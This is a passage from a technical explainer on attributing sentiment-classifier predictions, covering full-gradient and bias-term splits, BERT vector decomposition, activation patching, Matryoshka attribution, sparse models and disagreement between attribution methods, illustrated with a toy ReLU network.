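In You and colleagues' comparison, rollout correlated with erasure at only 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDb. Such results are compatible with both sides of the 2019 dispute. Attention is part of how the model computes its answer and can show which tokens a head reads from, but the critics are right that attention shares alone don't measure how much each word contributes to the score.

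## Can a score be divided exactly among bias terms and components?

Gradient times input gives both words in "not good" a contribution of 0, although the toy network's score is −1, which comes from a bias term. Dividing the score among the bias terms as well as the words can account for the whole score of a ReLU network without a baseline, but it does not always show why the text got its label.

### The full-gradient identity

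Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, write the score of a ReLU network as

score = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

The first sum is gradient times input. The second sum likewise multiplies each bias term in the network by the rate at which the score changes with that term.

The formula holds because the score scales with the inputs and bias terms. If we double all of them and keep the weights fixed, every value before the first ReLU doubles. Since ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), the hidden values double too, and so on up to the score. For "good", the toy network then gives 2·ReLU(2 + 1) − 2 = 4, twice its usual score of 2. The same works for any positive factor, so raising all inputs and bias terms by 1% raises the score f by 1% of f. For a small enough increase, we can also calculate the rise from the gradients, which gives 1% of the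 formula's right-hand side. The two results must match, so the right-hand side equals f.

In comments published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer noted that researchers already knew that gradient times input adds up to a ReLU network's score once the bias terms are included. The reviewer considered the extension to other functions novel, and this extension matters for transformers.

The toy network's scores divide as follows:

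| Text contains | "good" | "not" | Hidden bias term | Output bias term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| "not" and "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "not" only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

### Adding up and causing

For "not good", the output bias term is assigned the entire score of −1. But it contributes −1 to every text, including "good", so it can't explain why "not good" is negative and "good" is positive. The difference comes from the word "not", since removing it raises the score from −1 to 2.

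Between the first two rows, the share of "not" stays at 0 and the output bias term's share doesn't change. The 2 points from "good" and the 1 point from the hidden bias term disappear because "not" switches the hidden unit off. The split lists the amounts that reached the output, but not what stopped other amounts from reaching it.

A share of 0 doesn't make a parameter irrelevant either. The hidden bias term has a share of 0 in "not good", but raising it from 0.5 to 2 would make that text positive. The gradients describe the network only while no ReLU switches on or off.

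Srinivas and Fleuret recommend their split partly because it avoids the choice of a baseline, but the shares still depend on a similar choice, how the inputs are coded. Suppose the toy's second input were 1 when "not" is absent and 0 when it is present. The network 2·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1.5) − 1 would then give every text the same score as before. But the score of 2 for "good" would be split into 2 from "good", 4 from the absence of "not", −3 from the hidden bias term and −1 from the output bias term.

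The split can also start at a later layer. For "good", the toy's hidden value contributes 3 and the output bias term contributes −1, and this split is as exact as one that starts from the words. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, shows that such a split exists at every layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a picture of a gazelle had a score of 18.3 for "gazelle", but the hidden values contributed negative amounts in many layers. The bias terms of later layers contributed the rest.

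Grabska-Barwińska then removed the network's bias terms and retrained it, so that the hidden values alone accounted for the full score in every layer. The signed attribution maps became more accurate, but the best visual explanations did not improve. She concludes that completeness isn't essential for interpretability. The toy network also supports this conclusion, since a complete split can still assign none of the score to "not".

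### What one number per word cannot express

Most attribution maps show one number per word and none for the bias terms. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that such a map cannot have both of two properties people tend to expect.

One is completeness, which they define loosely as being able to recover the score from the map and the input together. (With a baseline, it means being able to recover the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, given the baseline's map as well.) The other is weak dependence. A ReLU network follows a single linear formula, w·x + b, as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. Weak dependence requires the map to depend only on w and b, so the map must be the same for every input in the region where the formula applies.

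Their proof relies on the formula having more numbers than the map. With D inputs, the formula has D weights and one constant, but the map has only D numbers. Two different formulas must therefore share a map, and since they give different scores somewhere in the region, the map cannot determine the score. This assumes that the map changes smoothly with the formula. Otherwise, one could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits, but the map would be unreadable.

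Integrated gradients is complete, so it has to give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret's example is a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 if neither input exceeds 1, 3·x1 + x2 if both do, and 0 otherwise. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions are:

| Input | x1 | x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

At all three points the function is 3·x1 + x2, so it is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. Yet x2 receives the larger attribution at the first point, the two receive equal attributions at the second, and x1 receives the larger one at the third. This happens because the path from the baseline starts in the other region, where x2 matters more.

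No ReLU network can compute this function exactly, because it has jumps, but the toy network behaves similarly. "Not good" and "not" lie in the same region, where the score is always −1, yet integrated gradients gives "not" a contribution of −2 in the first text and −1 in the second. Srinivas and Fleuret call results like these counter-intuitive. They are a problem only if the attribution is meant to describe how the model responds near the text. Integrated gradients describes how the score changes along the path from the baseline to the text, which can differ between two texts in the same region.

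Full-gradients avoid the conflict by using more numbers, one for each input and one for each bias term. Wherever the toy model's hidden unit is off, both input gradients are 0 and the bias terms' shares are 0 and −1, which is enough to recover the score.

Input gradients alone can stay the same when the label changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show that in a network of the form w₁·ReLU(w₀·x + b₀) + b₁, the gradient for x stays the same under any change to b₁ and under small changes to b₀. If the toy model's output bias term were −5 instead of −1, the score for "good" would be −2 and the label would be negative, but gradient times input would still give "good" a contribution of +2.

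Integrated gradients and Shapley values would not reflect this change either, because they divide the difference between the text's score and the baseline's, and the output bias term cancels in that difference. Anyone using these methods to learn why a classifier labels too many reviews negative could therefore miss a badly set output bias term.

### Assigning the bias terms to the words

*Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) keeps one number per input and divides the bias terms among the inputs. It starts from the same linear formula, w·x + b, where b is the combined contribution of all the bias terms. The algorithm begins at the output and divides the bias term there among the units of the layer below. It adds each unit's share to that unit's own bias contribution, divides the total among the units of the next layer down, and continues until it reaches the inputs. The inputs'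 shares add up to b, so the shares and the gradient-times-input values together add up to the score.

The algorithm needs a rule for dividing a bias term, and Wang and colleagues propose three. Suppose a unit receives +2 from "superb" and −1 from "dull", and has a bias term of −0.5. Their first rule treats a negative bias term as a correction for positive contributions that are too large, so "superb" gets most of the −0.5. The shares are proportional to exp(2) and exp(−1), which gives "superb" −0.48 and "dull" −0.02. If the bias term were +0.5, "dull" would get most of it.

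This is hard to justify as a description of the network, because the unit adds −0.5 whether or not "superb" is in the text. The rule also fails for "not good" in the toy network, because it excludes units that contribute nothing. The only hidden unit contributes 0, so no unit can receive the −1. A larger layer will usually have some active units, but the shares they receive are still a convention.

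Wang and colleagues' argument for taking bias terms seriously comes from an experiment with image classifiers. They trained networks normally, then classified the test images using only one part of the linear formula (accuracy in %):

| Dataset | Whole formula | Only w·x | Only b |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 |

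A network has the same bias terms for every input, but b varies because a hidden unit's bias term reaches the output only when the unit is on, which depends on the weights and the input. This makes it possible for b alone to identify the right one of ten image classes 62% of the time. In the toy network, b is 2·0.5 − 1 = 0 for "good" and −1 for "not good", where the hidden unit is off. With a cut-off of −0.5, b alone would separate the two texts.

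The last column therefore doesn't measure how much information the bias terms contain about the classes. When Wang and colleagues trained networks without bias terms, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.0 points, much less than the table might suggest.

### Implicit bias terms in transformers

Everything so far relies on ReLU. For other functions, Srinivas and Fleuret replace the curve with its tangent at the current value z:

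σ(z) = σ′(z)·z + b_σ

They call the remainder, b_σ, an implicit bias term. Despite the name it is not a parameter, since the network's activations determine it anew for each text. For GELU, the implicit bias term is −0.24 at z = 1 and −0.29 at z = 1.5. If the toy network used GELU instead of ReLU, its scores would divide like this:

| Text contains | "good" | "not" | Hidden bias term | Output bias term | Implicit bias term | Score |
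|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2.25 | 0 | 1.13 | −1 | −0.58 | 1.80 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.27 | −0.53 | 0.13 | −1 | −0.18 | −1.31 |

With the smooth curve, "not" can receive a negative share, though the output bias term still dominates. The split is still exact, but only because the implicit bias term is defined as whatever remains after the other shares are subtracted. The split therefore explains less when this term makes up more of the score.

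Attention leaves a large remainder. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that when a network multiplies two quantities that each satisfy the full-gradient identity, the shares add up to twice the product. An attention head multiplies queries by keys and attention shares by values. For the previous section's example head, whose output was −0.76, the gradient-times-input contributions add up to −1.60, so an implicit bias term of +0.84 must cancel the excess.

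Layer normalisation is worse, because doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation and so leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The gradient in the direction of the vector is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. Mehri and colleagues prove this for the full operation, ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The entire output of the normalisation, before the learned gain and shift, is thus an implicit bias term.

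In BERT, this makes the split almost useless. BERT normalises each token's starting vector before the first layer, so gradient times input at that vector is practically zero for every token of every review. Its last layer also ends with a normalisation, so all the shares from before that step, including those of the earlier bias terms, must add up to zero. With a linear head, the score consists of one large implicit bias term, the last normalisation's shift and any bias terms in the head.

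The remedy is to treat some activations as constants when computing the gradients. CP-LRP, the method from *XAI for Transformers*, does this for the attention shares and the standard deviation in layer normalisation. Mehri and colleagues also hold GELU's ratio of output to input (the gate) constant, as does AttnLRP. With these quantities held constant, the inputs and the ordinary bias terms account for the whole score. In the GELU version of the toy, the score for "not good" divides into 0.62 for "good", −1.23 for "not", 0.31 for the hidden bias term and −1 for the output bias term.

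Treating the gate as a constant has a drawback similar to that of CP-LRP. The gate is 0.93 for "good" and 0.31 for "not good", so one effect of "not" is to lower the gate, and treating the gate as a constant hides that effect.

Mehri and colleagues' correction can still produce better rankings. They tested it on vision transformers by deleting parts of an image in order of attributed importance. On one model, it raised the average score of a full-gradient variant from 48.1 to 62.8, compared with 26.9 for a random order. Plain gradient times input got worse on X-ray images, falling from 25.5 to 21.6, although they describe the improvement as universal.

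There is less evidence for text. A 2024 review of gradient methods by Wang and colleagues (not the group that wrote *Bias Also Matters*) says it was not yet known how to adapt full-gradients to language tasks. Since a transformer adds each bias term at every position, one could list the term's share at each token. But as with attention, a share at a position in a later layer does not necessarily belong to the word at that position.

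### The four parts of a BERT vector

Instead of dividing the score directly, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, divided the vector that BERT computes for a token:

final vector = input part + attention part + feed-forward part + bias part

e = i + h + f + c

This works because BERT keeps adding to its vectors. After attention, and again after the feed-forward part, a layer computes

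y = g ⊙ (x + S(x) − m)/s + b

Here x is the old vector, S(x) the output of the attention or feed-forward step, m the mean and s the standard deviation of the numbers in x + S(x). The gain g and shift b are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. If we take m and s as given for this text, the formula only adds and rescales. Each part of x can then pass through separately, divided by s and multiplied by g. For the starting vector x₀, repeating this through all the normalisations gives

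i = (g₁ ⊙ g₂ ⊙ …)/(s₁·s₂·…) ⊙ x₀

The other parts are sums of what each layer adds, rescaled by the normalisations that follow. Mickus and colleagues checked that all the parts together add up to BERT's actual vectors to within 0.0000001.

They measured each part's share as its dot product with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length. The four shares add up to 1. The results for pretrained BERT-base come from 10,000 sentences of European Parliament proceedings:

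| Part | What it collects | Share of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Input, i | Word, position and segment embeddings | 0.045 at the last layer |
| Attention, h | Outputs of the heads, without bias terms | Never above 0.3 on average in any layer |
| Feed-forward, f | Outputs of the feed-forward steps, without their final bias terms | 0.4 or more in most layers |
| Bias, c | Most bias terms, and the means that normalisation subtracts | Up to 0.23 at the last layer |

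The bias part is surprisingly large, given that it comes mostly from 0.1% of the parameters, and in layer 11 it is the largest of the four parts. However, it differs from the total effect of the bias terms. It includes the subtracted means, which are activations and vary from text to text. It also leaves out the query bias terms and those of the expanding feed-forward step. These act inside softmax and GELU, so their effects end up in the attention and feed-forward parts.

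The parts are also not independent, because each s depends on the whole vector and the attention shares depend on everything in earlier layers. The feed-forward part is especially hard to break down further. When Mickus and colleagues tried to predict each feed-forward step's output with a linear formula, the formula left 30% to 60% of the variation unexplained.

A part's size, its information and its effect can differ greatly, as an experiment on predicting hidden words shows. BERT's own output layer guessed 57.3% of the words correctly with all four parts, but only 32.5% without the bias part. When the researchers trained a new output layer for each combination, leaving out the bias part made almost no difference (55.5% against 55.7%). With the bias part alone, accuracy was only 9.7%, not far above the 6% from always guessing "the". BERT's own output layer evidently depends on the bias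 part, even though that part contains little information about the missing word.

Mickus and colleagues also examined two fine-tuned versions of BERT-base. In both, the input and bias parts had much lower shares than in the pretrained model, and the feed-forward part seemed to dominate the final vector. The attention part's share changed most, judging by how weakly its values in the fine-tuned and pretrained models correlated. One model changed mostly in layer 8 and above, while the other also changed a lot in the attention part of the first layer.

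One of the two models was trained to find names of people, places and organisations, and the other to answer questions about a passage. Their patterns of change had little in common, so we can't assume that a sentiment classifier would follow either. The measurements cover all the tokens in a sentence, whereas BERT's sentiment head uses only the vector at the classification marker.

### From the vector to the score

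If the head is linear, the split of the vector becomes an exact split of the score. Let w be the head's weights for "positive" minus its weights for "negative", and β the difference between any bias terms it has for the two labels. Then

score = w·e + β = w·i + w·h + w·f + w·c + β

These shares can differ greatly from the shares of the vector. Suppose a vector (4, 2) is the sum of two parts, (3, 0) and (1, 2). By Mickus and colleagues' measure, the first part has a share of 0.6. If the head uses only the second number, the score is 2 and the first part contributes nothing. A bias part that makes up 23% of the vector could contribute almost nothing to the sentiment score, or most of it.

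The usual implementation of BERT's classification head is not linear. Before the final matrix described in the first section, it has another layer, which multiplies the vector at the marker by a 768-by-768 matrix, adds bias terms and applies the function tanh to each number. The score becomes

score = w·tanh(P·e + p) + β

Here P is the extra matrix and p its bias terms. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so applying it to each part and adding the results doesn't give the same number as applying it to their sum. If two parts each contribute 1 to one of these numbers, tanh turns their total of 2 into 0.96, but applying tanh to each part separately gives 0.76 twice, or 1.52 together.

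The 0.96 can still be split exactly, but only by adopting a further convention. Replacing tanh with its tangent line gives each part 0.07 and leaves 0.82 as an implicit bias term. Dividing the score in proportion to each part's input to tanh gives each 0.48. Adding the parts one at a time gives 0.76 to the first and 0.20 to the second. Carrying the four-part split over to the score without such a choice would require fine-tuning BERT with a head that has no tanh layer.

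## Which components and weights produce a prediction?

An exact split of the score can assign zero to "not" in "not good", so it is a poor guide to what a prediction depends on. Researchers usually find out which attention heads, layers or weights matter by changing them and measuring the effect on the score.

### Ranking components by patching

Activation patching needs two reviews that differ in one word and have opposite labels. Tigges and colleagues give the example of "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher patches activations from the first review into the run on the second, one component at a time. The normalised effect of a component is

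effect = (patched score − score of "terrible") / (score of "great" − score of "terrible")

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full score of the first review. If the reviews score 4 and −4, and patching one head raises the −4 to −2, that head's effect is 0.25. Averaging each head's effect over many pairs gives a ranking of the heads. Both reviews in a pair need the same number of tokens so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

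Patching a token's whole vector after layer 5 carries over everything the first five layers added there, so it shows where the difference between the reviews is located at that stage. Patching one head's output shows what that head adds.

Patching can affect the score and the label differently. With scores of 4 and −4, any patch that moves the score more than halfway from one to the other changes the label. This is probably why patching the nine-head circuit in GPT-2 flipped 97% of the outputs but moved the score only 75% of the way.

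This kind of ranking covers only what differs between the two reviews. A head that recognises film reviews in general has nearly the same activation in both runs, so its effect is close to 0 even if the model needs it. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023), which patched one head at a time, therefore treats its ranking as suggestive evidence and not as the full circuit (all the components that perform the task).

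### Why the effects do not add up

Suppose the toy network's two inputs came from two earlier components, one that detects "good" and one that detects "not". The text "good" scores 2 and the text "not" scores −1. Patching in each direction gives these normalised effects:

| Component patched | From "good" into "not" | From "not" into "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" detector | 0 | 2/3 |
| "not" detector | 1/3 | 1 |
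| Sum of the two | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Both at once | 1 | 1 |

The middle column measures whether restoring one component in the run on "not" recovers the score. Restoring the "good" detector has no effect while "not" still switches the hidden unit off. The last column measures whether changing one component in the run on "good" removes the difference in score. Changing the "not" detector is enough to remove all of it.

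Real transformers have more sources of interaction, including softmax and normalisation. Tigges and colleagues also mention self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for a change to an earlier one. Effects can still be nearly additive, as they were for the phrases and the punctuation in the stories about parties, but the researchers had removed one source of interaction there by fixing the attention shares.

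A complete account of the interactions would require patching every combination of components, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n components (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*). BERT-base has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward parts, so patching them one at a time takes 156 runs per pair of reviews, while patching every combination would take about 10⁴⁷. Even patching one neuron at a time would take 32 million runs for 872 pairs, because the feed-forward parts contain 36,864 neurons.

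Gradients can estimate all the single patches at once:

estimated effect = (activation in this run − activation in the other run) · gradient of the score

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. In the toy's run on "good", the method correctly estimates a drop of 2 for the "good" detector, but it estimates a drop of 4 for the "not" detector, where the true drop is 3. In the run on "not", both gradients are 0, so the method misses the 1 point that patching the "not" detector would add. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along the line between the two runs. It attributes 1 point to the "good" detector and 2 to the "not" detector, which add up to the full difference of 3.

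Arora and colleagues found that the less successful gradient methods ranked attention heads much as their own method did, but ranked feed-forward parts differently. The results of actual patching were closer to those of their method. It therefore seems sensible to use gradients to select candidates and then patch each one individually.

### Learning one ranking for circuits of every size

Another approach is to train a mask, which gives every component a number between 0 and 1. At 1, the component keeps its own activation, and at 0 it takes the activation from the other text. Earlier methods add a penalty for each component kept, and a given penalty produces a circuit of roughly one size. Matryoshka attribution trains a single ranking for all sizes:

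1. Every component i starts with an importance value s_i of 0.
2. Each training step draws a pair of texts and a random budget k, between 1 and the number of components minus 1.
3. The mask for component i is σ(s_i + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The program chooses c so that all the masks add up to k.
4. The model runs on the first text, with every component's activation mixed according to its mask.
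5. A loss function measures how much of the model's preference for the first text's answer has disappeared, and its gradient adjusts the importance values.

Suppose three components have importance values of 2, 0 and −1. With a budget of 1, their masks are 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. With a budget of 2, they are 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. A larger budget raises every mask but never changes the order, so the ten most important components are always among the top twenty. The name refers to this nesting, as in Russian dolls.

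After one step of simple gradient descent, the importance values are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training adjusts them to account for how the components work together. When Arora and colleagues trained separate masks for many sizes, it took about 50 times as much computation.

Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on average at ranking the connections between components on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, while the runner-up on the public leaderboard scored 1.95. The benchmark covers 12 combinations of tasks and models, with models ranging from the small GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people a sentence refers to, but not sentiment.

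The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of the components, then 0.2% and so on up to 100%, and replaces the activations of the rest. Each time, it measures what fraction of the full model's score remains. The result is the area under the curve of these fractions. Arora and colleagues name two weaknesses of this metric:

- The fraction has no upper limit. A circuit that leaves out components which lower the score can score higher than the full model, and this can make up for poor results at other sizes. If all the fractions stayed between 0 and 1, the area could not exceed 1, so a result of 5.6 depends on such overshooting.
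- Large circuits dominate the area. Half of it comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the components, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 there.

They therefore added a second metric, compactness, which counts how often the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight. On this metric, Matryoshka attribution scored either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the kind of component. Its large lead on the leaderboard thus overstates its advantage for finding small circuits.

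### Restoring weights to their pretrained values

Masks can also rank the changes that fine-tuning made to the parameters. The mixture is then between two versions of the model:

parameters = pretrained + mask · (fine-tuned − pretrained)

In the toy network, suppose pretraining had produced a weight of −1 on "not" and a hidden bias term of 1, and fine-tuning changed them to −2 and 0.5. There are four ways to combine the old and new values:

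| Weight on "not" | Hidden bias term | Score for "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −1 |
| Pretrained | Fine-tuned | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | Pretrained | −1 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 1 |

Restoring the weight alone raises the score by 1, while restoring the bias term alone has no effect, so the weight ranks first. The change in the bias term still matters, because restoring it along with the weight adds another point.

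Arora and colleagues demonstrated Matryoshka attribution on chat models' refusals, where a small part of the weight changes accounted for most of the behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a run of it on a sentiment classifier. The closest experiment is by Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and looked for a tiny set of fine-tuned values that would work when copied into the pretrained model. They started with the parameters that had changed most, then used a short optimisation to add some and remove others.

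The partly restored model, with at most 0.01% of the parameters copied (fewer than 8,500), reached 92.4% accuracy, and the fully fine-tuned model reached 92.3%. The two models still gave different labels to 4.7% of the test texts, and the partly restored model was less overconfident.

The other 99.99% of the parameters were still essential. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the unselected parameters to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model failed without retraining, even when they kept 90% of the parameters. Copying only the parameters that had changed most worked much less well than copying the optimised selection, so the size of a change is again a poor guide to its importance.

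Copying only the fine-tuned bias terms also failed, although training only the bias terms gave 92.4% accuracy in the same study. Full fine-tuning and bias-only training evidently reach similar accuracy by changing the model in different ways.

Whether a small set exists depends on the training procedure. Panigrahi and colleagues found one after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. After training with AdamW, a more common algorithm, they found no set this small that performed well unless they penalised changes to the parameters during fine-tuning. In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks together, the parameters selected for SST-2 also improved performance on customer reviews, which suggests the model reuses some changes for both tasks.

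Matryoshka attribution could extend this experiment to a BERT classifier. A researcher would group the parameters into weight-matrix rows and bias vectors, keep the fine-tuned classification head, and train the mask on SST-2 reviews with random budgets. The loss could use the score directly, so training would not need the reinforcement learning that Arora and colleagues used to evaluate whole answers.

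The researcher would then restore progressively more groups to their pretrained values and plot the accuracy and average score on reviews not used to train the mask. Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds and with both training algorithms would show whether the same groups rank highest each time. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen groups would show how much of the result is due to the ranking.

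### Splitting activations instead of replacing them

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, avoid separate runs with changed activations. Their method, CD-T, splits every activation into a part β that comes from the words or components of interest and a part γ that comes from everything else. For ReLU, the part of the output assigned to β is

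½ · [ReLU(β) + ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(γ)]

This is the Shapley value for two players. If we choose "not" in the toy example "not good" and group the hidden bias term with everything else, β is −2 and γ is 1.5. The formula gives −0.75, and multiplying by the next weight, 2, gives −1.5. In attention, CD-T splits only the values, so like CP-LRP it misses a word's influence on the attention weights.

CD-T can also measure a phrase's contribution. Hsu and colleagues used it to find the phrases that contributed most strongly in a BERT-base classifier with 92.4% accuracy on SST-2. The positive ones included "fun" and "a beautiful madness", and the negative ones included "not", "awful" and "the movie fails". All the phrases they found had the expected sentiment, but this does not show that the contribution scores were correct.

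They also asked eleven graduate students to tell the classifier from a damaged copy, which was 60.9% accurate, using only the explanations. CD-T helped the students about as much as integrated gradients did, and more than LIME and SHAP. With LIME or SHAP, the students did about as well as they would have by guessing. Randomly shuffling only 5% of the weights had caused the damage, so a classifier that tolerates some deletions can still be very sensitive to wrong values.

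CD-T ranks a head by treating the difference between the head's activation and its average activation as β and following that difference to the output. This takes one run, whereas path patching, which replaces the activation along one connection at a time, needs two. The ranking uses the absolute size of the effect, so it does not show whether a head favours "positive" or "negative".

Hsu and colleagues built a circuit for a BERT-base model that reads cancer severity scores from pathology reports, not for a sentiment classifier. Their circuit reproduced more of the model's output for the correct class than the circuit from path patching did (46.0% compared with 41.9%), but it used 30 heads instead of 18.

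A large contribution does not guarantee a large effect on the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced contributions backwards through GPT-2 small as it completed sentences with the name that occurs only once. First-layer components received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts that removed the task. Components that earlier patching experiments had identified as important mostly lost credit on the control prompts. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a bias term. In sentiment classification, comparing each head's credit on "good" and "not good" could separate heads that respond to negation from heads that contribute about the same amount to every review.

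### Why a single weight seldom has one meaning

Reading the weights directly, without any test inputs, would be simpler. This works in the toy network because each input has its own dimension, and the weight of −2 clearly belongs to "not". Real models have far more words and features than dimensions, so words and features have to share dimensions. Suppose the toy network also represented the neutral word "plot" with the vector (0.6, 0.8). The existing weights would turn this into 0.6 − 2·0.8 = −1, as if "plot" were negative. Changing the −2 to correct this would also change how the network treats "not".

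Anthropic's researchers call such unwanted connections interference weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), they examined a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained to predict the next token in English text and code. They multiplied its matrices together to get the roughly 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs.

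To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to an output token instead raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model normally outweigh this connection, so it has only a small, harmful effect.

Helpful and harmful connections occur at all sizes, so a connection's size is a poor guide to its function. For example, token positions have little control over one feature that responds to line breaks, even though they supply its largest positive connections. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount like a bias term.

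When the researchers removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output, the model's loss, which was about 3.3 at the end of training, rose by only 0.01. But nearly half of the connections they sampled were helpful on average, so removing interference would still leave tens of millions of connections to interpret in this tiny model.

### Parameter decomposition and sparse models

One response to this problem is to divide the weight matrices into more meaningful parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does this for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that predicts the next token in general text. It expresses each matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output.

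A second network learns which subcomponents matter for each token. The training procedure then turns the others down or off, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. The combination matters because removing two subcomponents that add 3 and −3 has no effect, while removing only one changes the result. Braun and colleagues count both as important here.

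About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token. Keeping only those that mattered raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition held up reasonably well against about 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, but not against 160.

Most query and key subcomponents were spread over several attention heads, so a ranking of heads may split one mechanism across several entries. One subcomponent in an attention layer's value matrix responds to words such as "and" and "but". A comparable part in a sentiment classifier might help it process "superb acting, but a dull plot", though Braun and colleagues did not test this.

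To make circuits easier to interpret, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that each required choosing between two next tokens. On average, the circuits for these tasks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

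One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its weights can be read almost like a program. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end.

Another circuit counts open brackets by averaging over the text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

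Sparse models need much more computation than dense models to reach the same performance, and Gao and colleagues could not yet scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, Drori repeated the approach and found that some of the resulting small circuits did not match what the model computed.

A milder method makes attention sparse in a model that has already been trained. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), 9 heads accounted for 90% of a GPT-2 model's behaviour on a copying task after this treatment, compared with 61 heads in the ordinary version. Parameter decomposition, weight-sparse training and the study of interference weights have produced no comparable results for sentiment classifiers.

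## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

Attribution methods often rank the words of the same text differently. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested this on sentiment classifiers built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They fine-tuned three models on SST-2 and three on IMDb, and ran several methods on 500 test texts per model. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods put every pair of tokens in the same order, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

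| Methods compared | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout and integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.18 |

DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a baseline text and passes the differences back through the layers. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP estimate Shapley values by building on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, so the first two rows show the most agreement, as one would expect. Even in those rows, a τ of 0.50 means that the methods order a quarter of token pairs differently. A τ of 0.05 means agreement barely better than chance.

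More recent work on other tasks has found a similar pattern. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME were among the methods that agreed most, but their sets of top words had an average overlap of only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Erasure and integrated gradients gave different numbers for "not good" in the toy network because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking that two methods use the same score, the same units (tokens or whole words), the same baseline and enough samples before treating a disagreement as substantive.

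Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by how well it agrees with other methods. They suggest asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) preferred integrated gradients for sentiment partly because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". If a classifier relied on an actor's name, a faithful attribution would highlight the name and look worse to a human judge.

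### Removing and keeping words

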